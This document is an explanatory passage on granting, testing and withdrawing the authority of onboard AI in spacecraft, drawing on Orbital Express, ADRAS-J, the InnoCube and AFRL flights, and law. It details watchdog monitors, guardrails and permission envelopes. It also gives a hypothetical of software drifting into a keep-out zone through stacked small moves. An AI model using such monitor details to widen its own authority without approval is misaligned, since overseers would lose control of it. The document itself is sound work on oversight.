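The team began with the two spacecraft attached. In April 2007 ASTRO passed propellant and a battery to NextSat at the lowest level of autonomy, in which the software stopped at several points until the ground sent an "approval to proceed". Later tests would need fewer approvals, and the highest level would need none, according to Boeing, ASTRO's builder, as relayed in Defense Industry Daily's *Orbital Express*. Before any free flight, ASTRO's robotic arm moved NextSat through a series of positions to test the sensors, keeping hold of it in case a sensor lost the target. Some of these positions were beyond the range in which engineers expected the sensors to work. *Orbital Express Advanced Video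 Guidance Sensor*, by Howard, Heaton and colleagues, reports the results.

| Date in 2007 | What ASTRO did | Part played by the ground |
|---|---|---|
| April | Transferred propellant and a battery while attached | Gave several approvals along the way |
| 5 May | Backed off 10 m, waited about an hour and docked | None during the test |
| 11 May | Backed off 30 m, then aborted at 10 m on the way back | Planned the recovery |
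| 16 June | Circled NextSat and captured it, in a five-hour test | None during the test |
| End of June | Approached from 7 km and captured NextSat with its arm | Stepped in briefly to align the docking ports |

Spaceflight Now reported that ASTRO did most of the first free flight while out of contact with the ground. Relying on people would have been awkward anyway. Knight, Chouinard and colleagues (2014) explain in *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness* that each ground station saw the spacecraft for only about five minutes at a time. Relay satellites were nearly always in view, but they carried less data and other missions also needed them.

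The abort on 11 May came when the computer that processed ASTRO's sensor data failed. *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo* (Clark, 2007) describes how the fault software prioritised avoiding NextSat above everything else and sent ASTRO towards a point about 120 metres away. ASTRO then went into free drift while the ground team worked on the problem, and the two spacecraft ended up several kilometres apart. The abort prevented a collision, but it left ASTRO farther away than its sensors were set up to handle in that test, and the two spacecraft stayed apart for eight days.

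Controllers switched to a spare computer and worked out a path back. ASTRO flew the last part of that path and docked by itself. Its laser sensor picked up NextSat at 150 metres, although the team had planned to use it only within 120 metres and had tested it on the ground only to 100 metres.

The failure also interrupted the growth in ASTRO's authority. The team stopped for nearly a month to study what had gone wrong, according to SpaceNews, and *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end* (Clark, 2007) reports that DARPA approved further free flights only after a review. When people stopped approving individual steps, they still decided whether each test should go ahead. They intervened briefly in the last test, weeks after ASTRO had managed a capture without help, which suggests that it was worth keeping people available.

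*Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, Boeing, 2012) reports six rendezvous exercises, with stops at distances including 4 km, 1 km, 500 metres, 120 metres and 10 metres. None ended in a collision, but six exercises are too few to rule out a high risk. Even if the chance of a collision were 39% each time, all six would avoid one 5% of the time. The target, NextSat, was also cooperative and built by the same programme for the purpose, so the results are much weaker evidence about approaching a dead rocket stage.

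### ADRAS-J's two aborts

In 2024, the Japanese inspection satellite ADRAS-J approached the upper stage of a rocket launched in 2009. The stage is about 11 metres long and weighs about 3 tonnes. Astroscale owned and operated the satellite, while JAXA set the safety requirements and specified four services, from the rendezvous to a safe departure. The stage turned out to be almost still, with one end facing Earth.

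ADRAS-J first tracked the stage from several hundred kilometres away, using sensors that measured only its direction. On 23 May it came within 50 metres. On 19 June it started to fly around the stage at that distance, but about a third of the way round, its collision-avoidance system detected an unexpected problem with the spacecraft's attitude and moved it away. Astroscale (2024) explains that if the software finds a fault while the target is closer than a set distance, it performs one of several types of abort, depending on the spacecraft's position and direction of travel.

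Engineers found the cause, and ADRAS-J returned to 50 metres on 14 July. It completed fly-arounds on 15 and 16 July and a third in August. Images from the fly-arounds showed no major damage to the fitting that a later mission, ADRAS-J2, is meant to grab.

Astroscale also wanted to get closer than JAXA required, to the point from which ADRAS-J2 would start using its robotic arm. An attempt on 17 July reached 20 metres. On 30 November, ADRAS-J flew straight in from 50 metres behind the stage, moved to about 15 metres below the fitting and held its position there. Another problem with its attitude relative to the stage then triggered an abort before it reached the planned point, according to Astroscale (2024). The company was still looking for the cause in December.

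Both aborts took the satellite away safely, and Astroscale presents them as proof that its safeguards work. But at least two of the nine observations and close approaches in the company's timeline ended early because of a fault. During an inspection, such a fault only causes a delay. ADRAS-J2 will have to close a gripper on the stage, and a similar fault at that point would leave it with worse options, since a half-attached satellite cannot simply fly away.

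### Envelopes for inspection and final approach

These two records are for the servicer and rocket stage in the earlier examples. The settings are invented.

| Field | Inspection from a distance | Final approach |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One named rocket stage, identified by its orbit and its shape | One named fitting on that stage |
| Action class | Circle on the approved ellipse, take images, retreat | Fly straight to the fitting, grip it, retreat |
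| Change limit | Never closer than 40 m; 20 cm/s of delta-v in total | Closing speed of 5 cm/s, or 1 cm/s in the last metre; within 1 m of the planned line; 50 cm/s of delta-v in total |
| Validity window | 48 hours from approval | One attempt, starting in the first two minutes of a named ten-minute pass |
| Information condition | Two independent sensors agree on distance to within 5 m; path stays outside the 15 m zone for six hours if the thrusters stop | Two independent sensors agree on distance to within 10 cm; stage rotates at under 0.1 degrees per second; thrusters and gripper passed a test at the hold point; live link to the ground |
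| Ground-authority trigger | Refer to the ground if the sensors disagree, the stage's rotation changes or the servicer has retreated | Refer to the ground after any retreat, or if the fitting looks different from the inspection images |

In both cases, the default action is to retreat to a safe distance using propellant reserved for this purpose, and permission to retreat does not expire.

The approach takes up to eight minutes, so it has to begin in the first two minutes of the pass. Suppose the pass starts at 14:00. If the operator's approval arrives at 14:01, the servicer leaves the hold point at once and should make contact by 14:09. If it arrives at 14:04, the servicer waits for another pass. The limit on rotation keeps the ends of the stage moving at about 1 cm/s or less, no faster than the servicer itself at contact.

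Requiring a live link is debatable. ASTRO docked without one, and the requirement means a brief radio fault could force a retreat from an otherwise good approach. A person also has little chance of diagnosing a sensor fault in eight minutes, but might notice something the software was not programmed to detect, such as a torn sheet of insulation across the fitting. It seems sensible to require the link for the first few attempts and drop the requirement once they have gone well, as DARPA's team did with its approvals.

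Once the gripper starts to close, the servicer has passed the commitment point, and losing the link should no longer trigger a retreat. A separate permission should then let the software either finish the grip or open it fully, depending on the touch sensor readings.

Permission to inspect must not imply permission for the final approach, because almost none of the conditions that make inspection safe still hold as the servicer moves closer. If it loses all its thrusters at 50 metres, it can keep circling the stage for hours, but if it loses them at 20 metres while approaching at 5 cm/s, it could drift into the stage within minutes. A 5-metre distance error is acceptable on the inspection ellipse but would make it impossible to grip the stage. Inspection also does not test the gripper or the effect of thruster exhaust on the stage at close range. ADRAS-J had completed three fly-arounds when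 it aborted its approach at 15 metres.

The software could also drift from one permission into the other. Suppose the inspection record had let the servicer move up to 5 metres closer whenever shadows hid part of the stage. Eight moves would take it from 50 metres to 10, inside the keep-out zone, without anyone approving an approach. The record therefore sets a minimum distance of 40 metres, however many moves the servicer makes. Operators should also keep only one of the two permissions active at a time, so that the software cannot leave the ellipse under the first and continue to the fitting under the second.

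## How authority is tested, granted and withdrawn

Before widening an envelope, operators need evidence that the software will behave well in situations it has not yet encountered in flight. Over several months in orbit, Orbital Express performed well enough for its operators to stop requiring approvals. Few missions can spend that long on testing in orbit, so most of the evidence has to be gathered on the ground.

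### Tests that respond to the AI

Engineers often test flight software by feeding it recorded data and checking that it runs correctly on the flight computer. Hobbs and colleagues, who published a testing framework for the Aerospace Corporation in 2026, consider this too weak for AI because recorded data does not change in response to the software's actions. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out each command, calculates the satellite's new state and feeds it back to the software.

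If the software orders a new turn every 10 seconds but the satellite takes 30 seconds to settle after each one, the satellite would never settle. A closed-loop test would reveal this, but every order might look sensible in a replay.

The framework uses closed-loop tests at every stage and gradually replaces simulated parts with real ones. Hobbs and colleagues applied it to a neural network for a small CubeSat. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a set direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It chose which way the satellite should face, and the ordinary attitude software made the turns.

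| Stage | What is real | What happened in the attitude test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing; textbook equations of motion | Training, then thousands of tests, including searches for conditions that would make the network fail |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing; a model of this particular satellite | More confidence in the network, and data for its performance monitor |
| Flight processor | The computer | Ten tests, which revealed an error in calculating the commands and showed that they came too often for the satellite to settle |
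| Physical hardware | The computer, attitude control board and reaction wheels | Eight tests, with no deliberate faults; behaviour close to that in flight |
| Robotic emulation | Moving mock-ups and their sensors | Skipped, because the network did not interpret images or other sensor data |
| Flight | Everything | The sensor followed the set direction, then turned away as the Sun approached, and stayed outside the 45-degree limit |

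A servicer that navigates by camera would need the stage this team skipped. Robots can move mock-ups of two spacecraft to test cameras and expose the software to real disturbances. Tests of a final approach should be close to full size, because a smaller scale magnifies the effect of errors in the robots' positions. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, a robot 2 centimetres out of place represents an error of 20 metres, which is more than the radius of the 15-metre keep-out zone in the earlier example.

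The simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the attitude in flight. The differences were largest while the satellite settled after large turns. Operators who rely on these simulations should add at least 5 degrees to the limit that protects a sensor from the Sun, and more after a large turn.

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they compared the simulations with the flight afterwards, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparison shows that the simulators reproduce the satellite's motion well, but not how closely the team could have forecast this flight. They acknowledge that an exact forecast is nearly impossible.

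### A warning six minutes ahead

The team also tested BetterNet, a *watchdog* program that monitors the quality of the AI's decisions. It uses the activity inside the neural network to predict how well the network will perform. In the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test. The satellite stopped meeting the 30-degree requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so a backup controller would have had nearly six minutes' warning.

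A simple geometric check might have given the same warning. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the set direction, no attitude can satisfy both requirements, and software can calculate the Sun's path in advance. One correct warning also doesn't show how often BetterNet would raise a false alarm. BetterNet rated this situation as similar to its training data, so the flight did not test whether it can recognise an unfamiliar one.

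The satellite also carried guardrails, Hobbs and colleagues' name for run-time assurance, but they left the results for a later paper.

### How many successes are enough

Ten tests on a processor can uncover faults, but they cannot show that failures are rare. If each test has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, engineers need

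$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

successes and no failures. That means 29 successes to rule out a failure rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If all eight hardware tests had succeeded, they would still have been compatible with a failure rate of 31%. A single failure raises the 299 tests to 473. These figures assume that the tests resemble the conditions in which the software will work.

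At three turns a day, the wildfire satellite could complete 299 turns in 100 days. At one thruster burn a week, it would need nearly six years to complete the same number of burns. A simulator can run thousands of burns overnight, but the results show how the software would behave in flight only if the simulator is accurate. Permission to burn must therefore depend more on independent checks and tight limits on the change each burn can make than on a flight record.

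### Four announcements, probably three flights

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the University of Würzburg's InnoCube satellite as the first successful test of an AI attitude controller in orbit. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced on 28 July that a neural network had pointed a CubeSat without human intervention. In August, the defence company Shield AI (2026) announced that its Hivemind software had flown on a satellite operated by NOVI Space, while Sedaro's software checked Hivemind's commands.

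The AFRL flight is probably the one in Hobbs and colleagues' case study. Both involved a CubeSat with a watchdog, guardrails and a network trained by reinforcement learning that steered towards an objective while avoiding a hazard. One of the case study's authors also works at AFRL. Neither organisation confirms the connection.

The Würzburg flight was another group's work, which Hobbs and colleagues cite. Shield AI's test used different software for a different job, although AFRL helps run the programme that funded Sedaro's part.

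| Flight | What the AI commanded | What checked it |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube | Torque of three reaction wheels | A "Safety Cage" that could switch the AI off |
| AFRL and Aerospace Corporation, if the same | Directions for the satellite to face | A watchdog and guardrails, which AFRL says ran without control |
| Shield AI and Sedaro | Imaging, pointing and power tasks | Sedaro's software, which had to approve each command |

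AFRL calls its flight a "pivotal shift" from AI that manages sensors to AI that controls a spacecraft's orientation. AI had already controlled InnoCube's orientation, and at a lower level, by driving the wheels directly.

#### InnoCube's 15 minutes

Djebko and colleagues trained their network entirely in simulation. They varied by up to 15% how easily the simulated satellite turned on each axis, so that the network would not depend on one exact model. At first they could test the network in orbit only by sending live commands, during passes of at most 12 minutes. Later the satellite could run the experiment unsupervised for up to 15 minutes.

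The time limit protects the battery, but it would not prevent a dangerous spin. At InnoCube's stated maximum torque, one wheel could bring the satellite from rest to about 40 degrees per second in 15 seconds. The Safety Cage had to guard against that by monitoring telemetry and, if a reading passed its limit, turning off the AI and putting the satellite into a safe idle state.

Flight experience also changed the design. The team had planned to use magnetic coils as well as the wheels, because the wheels' speed readings were unreliable at low speeds. In orbit, they found that the part of the network that controlled the wheels performed well enough alone, so they retrained it for independent use.

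The team reports steady pointing over repeated manoeuvres and compares it with the satellite's ordinary controller, a modest standard because its designers had not aimed for high performance. They measured attitude with gyros alone, from a starting direction they set themselves. The test shows that the network can turn a satellite by a chosen amount, but not that the satellite can find a real place on Earth, as the wildfire camera must.

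#### Shield AI's 189 commands

Over 24 hours, the NOVI satellite carried out 189 commands that Hivemind proposed and Sedaro's software approved. NOVI led a group of six satellites, but the other five were simulated, so the flight tested the software's decisions about a constellation more than the coordination of real satellites.

Shield AI does not report how many commands Sedaro's software refused. If it refused none, Hivemind may have performed very well, or the check may have been too lenient. Testers could find out by inserting a few commands that should fail, as supervisors can do to test human approvers.

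### Advice without control

In shadow mode, the AI makes decisions without controlling the satellite. This can reveal faults that ground tests missed. On LIME, for example, Whitney and Melville's agent was receiving wheel speeds in the wrong columns. The team also found that the satellite and the simulator used different units for some quantities.

Judging the AI's choices requires a record of its inputs as well as the choices themselves. Whitney and Melville at first sent down only the agent's outputs because of a limit on data, and they could not reliably match each choice to the telemetry behind it. They later sent the inputs as well.

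A high rate of agreement with the existing controller can also be misleading. One agent always chose to drift. If a satellite normally drifted 95% of the time, that agent would agree with the controller 95% of the time and be wrong whenever the satellite needed to charge or slow its wheels. Operators should count those cases separately and simulate them if they are too rare in flight.

Shadow mode has the same weakness as a replay, because someone else's commands determine what happens next. An agent might repeatedly recommend small turns that each look reasonable, but nobody would see their combined effect. Closed-loop simulation can test such sequences before the agent gains control.

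AFRL used shadow mode the other way round. Its neural network controlled the satellite while the watchdog and guardrails only recorded how they would have responded. This can show whether a guardrail would interrupt good decisions, but not whether it would take over smoothly or bring the satellite back to safety. A guardrail in shadow mode also offers no protection, so operators need some other active safeguard during the test.

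### One class of action at a time

Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early tests have focused on attitude control because it is simpler to train for and safer to test than movement along a path. A satellite can turn about three axes, while a servicer must also control its position in three directions.

Some evidence from pointing carries over to burns, because a controller that points accurately will help a satellite burn in the right direction. But operators can't learn from it whether the software chose the right time and size for the burn, or would notice that a thruster was delivering too little thrust.

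In a test on Advanced Space's CAPSTONE spacecraft, an onboard neural network designed a manoeuvre and a separate program called Safety Check validated it. An earlier attempt unintentionally tested how the system handled a software failure. Operators can allow a system to design a manoeuvre without allowing it to carry one out.

Whitney and Melville want to divide their model's functions so that operators can promote each one separately. This is harder if one neural network performs them all, because retraining it to save battery charge might also change how it handles the wheels. After such an update, the team should return the whole network to shadow mode until it passes the tests for every function again.

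### Who may change the envelope

On LIME, the agent's program checks a folder after each cycle for files with particular names and loads any it finds. The team can therefore replace the AI model or rewrite what the program does without sending up a complete new package. This was convenient, and fairly safe for an agent with no control over the satellite. If the agent could command the satellite, anyone able to place a file in that folder could change how the satellite behaved.

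The satellite should accept a new model or envelope only with a valid authentication code, which the ground station calculates from the file and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a matching code for a forged or altered file. Each update also needs a number higher than the last. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine update and send it again later, restoring a permission that operators had withdrawn.

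The delegation record should name the exact version of the model that has the permission and the tests that justified granting it. It can identify the model by a *hash*, a short string that is calculated from the model's file and changes if any part of the file does. When the satellite loads a model, it calculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If they differ, the model can run only in shadow mode.

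Widening an envelope should take two people with separate keys. The second person adds little protection if they only read the first person's summary. Hitomi's wrong thruster settings could have passed two such reviews, but a simulator run would probably have exposed them. One person can narrow an optional permission, because stricter tests never add an action, but removing a protective action should take two people.

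The satellite can make urgent reductions in the AI's authority by itself, but only people should reverse them. On the wildfire satellite, a disagreement between attitude sensors might cut the largest permitted turn from 25 degrees to 10, and three interventions by the onboard check in one orbit might put the AI in shadow mode. A harmless glitch will sometimes trigger a reduction that loses a day of fire images. That seems acceptable for a camera, provided that the reductions never remove the AI's permission to protect the satellite.

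### Limits that operators may not switch off

People under pressure can also make the envelope too wide. The STARS interface lets operators rank the filter's constraints and disable them. AFRL (2024) lists flexible teamwork between people and software among the programme's aims, and notes that these aims constrain one another.

An operator who can disable a constraint could save the mission if a broken temperature sensor made the filter block every manoeuvre. Ranking constraints helps when the filter cannot satisfy them all, as in the simulations where a rule about the Sun left inspection satellites with no permitted command.

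But an operator can switch off a limit without touching the disable button. If the filter gives up the lowest-ranked limit first, putting collision avoidance at the bottom makes it optional whenever limits conflict. The interface should therefore fix the most important limits at the top and let operators rearrange only the rest. An illustrative division for a servicer might be:

| Who may relax the limit | Limits |
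|---|---|
| The operator on duty, for one orbit | Staying near the target; keeping contact with the ground |
| Two people, for a stated period | Angle between a camera and the Sun; temperature; total fuel use |
| Nobody through this interface | Avoiding collisions; keeping enough power to survive |

Docking is no reason to disable collision avoidance, because the final-approach record already permits contact with one fitting.

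ECSS requires that the ground be able to force forbidden mode changes in exceptional circumstances, so no limit can be permanent. The mission's leaders could change a protected limit through the full approval process, but an operator could not remove it with one click during a difficult approach.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend early tests in which people set such boundaries and take over tasks from the software. A useful trial would give operators a faulty sensor that blocks a good manoeuvre, then check whether they disable the right limit and remember to restore it. If the override expired automatically, the limit would return even if they forgot.

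### Who answers for an onboard decision

Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and must authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. The treaty does not require a person to approve each action, so a state can permit onboard decisions, but it remains responsible for them.

The 1972 Liability Convention makes the *launching state* liable for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges the launch or provides the territory or facility, so there may be more than one. If a satellite falls and damages something on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state is liable only if the state or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

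Suppose the satellite in the earlier avoidance example follows its delegation record exactly, the other satellite moves unannounced, and they collide. The software cannot be at fault in law, so the claim would depend on what people did, such as whether they chose an unreasonable threshold, ignored tests that showed a problem or failed to publish the burn. That record and the satellite's log would be important evidence for either side. States bring claims under the convention, so national law and contracts determine whether a government can recover the money from the operator or its software supplier.

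National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) identifies three unresolved questions: who authorises a satellite's AI, who is liable when many companies contributed to it, and how anyone can audit it. In its example, seven companies and countries share the manufacture, software, launch, registration and operation of one satellite. A signed envelope would settle who authorised the AI and partly settle who is liable, because it records who chose the limits.

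For audits, the article recommends remote attestation, in which a satellite proves from orbit what software it is running. The proof could be a signed hash of the software, but the signing key should be kept in separate hardware. Otherwise, a compromised computer could report the hash of the approved program while running another.

Operators can sometimes change a satellite's AI after launch. AFRL sent its network to a CubeSat already in orbit, and Whitney and Melville built LIME's software so that they could replace the model. National Law Review therefore goes too far in claiming that operators have no meaningful opportunity to correct an AI system after launch. Its warning applies much better to a spacecraft without a command receiver, such as DART.

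#### Licences and the EU Space Act

Governments apply their treaty duties to companies mainly through licences. For example, the FCC's 2020 debris rules required applicants to certify that they would assess conjunction warnings and reduce the risk of collision if necessary. The rules did not specify whether a person or software should make the decision. SpaceX's half-yearly reports let the FCC see how many avoidance manoeuvres its automated fleet makes, but the FCC cannot judge from the count alone whether the software chose them well.

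The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact. The proposal is not binding, and the European Parliament and the Council can change it before they adopt it. Its safety duties would apply to the operator whether a person or a program chose the manoeuvre. Regulators could go further by making it a licence condition that operators submit the envelope within which the AI may act, submit the tests that support it, and give notice before widening it.

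### A military authority architecture

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* calls on the US Space Force to decide which choices a military satellite may make alone. The article proposes that doctrine set the thresholds and assign responsibility for mistakes, that designers build hardware locks into new spacecraft, and that each satellite keep a tamper-proof record of its decisions for commanders to audit once they regain contact.

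The case for written limits is strong, but the article's main example supports less autonomy than it suggests. In the example, a satellite in geosynchronous orbit has only seconds to escape an approaching spacecraft, and the delay in responding is attributed to signal travel time. A radio signal from the ground reaches that orbit in about 0.12 seconds. The delay comes from the time people need to notice the threat and get approval, which better warnings and decisions agreed in advance could shorten. A spacecraft approaching from 50 kilometres away at 10 metres per second takes 83 minutes to arrive.

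Jamming is a better reason for delegation, since operators cannot respond at all. Even then, evading a threat and deploying countermeasures are very different actions, though the article groups them together. A satellite that mistakes a harmless approaching spacecraft for a threat and moves away wastes propellant. If it attacks instead, a later audit can establish who was responsible but cannot undo the attack or the response to it. An authority architecture should therefore allow evasion under narrow limits and leave decisions about countermeasures to people, even at the risk of losing a satellite.

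### Registered authority profiles

Jesús Bernal Allende, who runs the consultancy IURUS, proposes a public register in an interview with Constellations, a publication of the space company Kratos. Operators would list each autonomous system's priorities, limits and conditions for human override. Other operators could consult this profile before their satellites came near. If two satellites negotiated who should move, each operator would have to honour the agreement as long as its software had stayed within its registered authority.

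Bernal Allende would judge a decision by whether it fell within the limits of the system's design, given the information the system had, rather than by whether a human would have done the same. This test is reasonable when software followed its rules, but any decision within badly written limits would also pass, so an inquiry also has to ask whether people should have granted the permission. He would hold operators liable for actions outside the registered limits even when the results were good, which at least gives them a reason to register the limits honestly.

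A register would help most with collision avoidance, where each operator needs to know what the other satellite will do. But an opponent could use the same information. If a profile disclosed that a satellite makes an avoidance manoeuvre whenever the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, someone could stage close passes just above that threshold. Each manoeuvre would use up to 8 cm/s of delta-v, including the return, so 25 passes could use up the 2 m/s that the earlier satellite had above its reserve. Military operators would have an even stronger reason to keep their profiles secret.

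A narrower register could avoid much of this problem. It could state whether a satellite can manoeuvre by itself, how much notice it gives, who normally moves and how to reach a person with authority to stop it. Licensing authorities could keep the exact thresholds confidential. Bernal Allende also calls the register IURUS, which is the name of his consultancy. Governments that adopted the idea would therefore need to decide who runs the register and who checks that the profiles are true.
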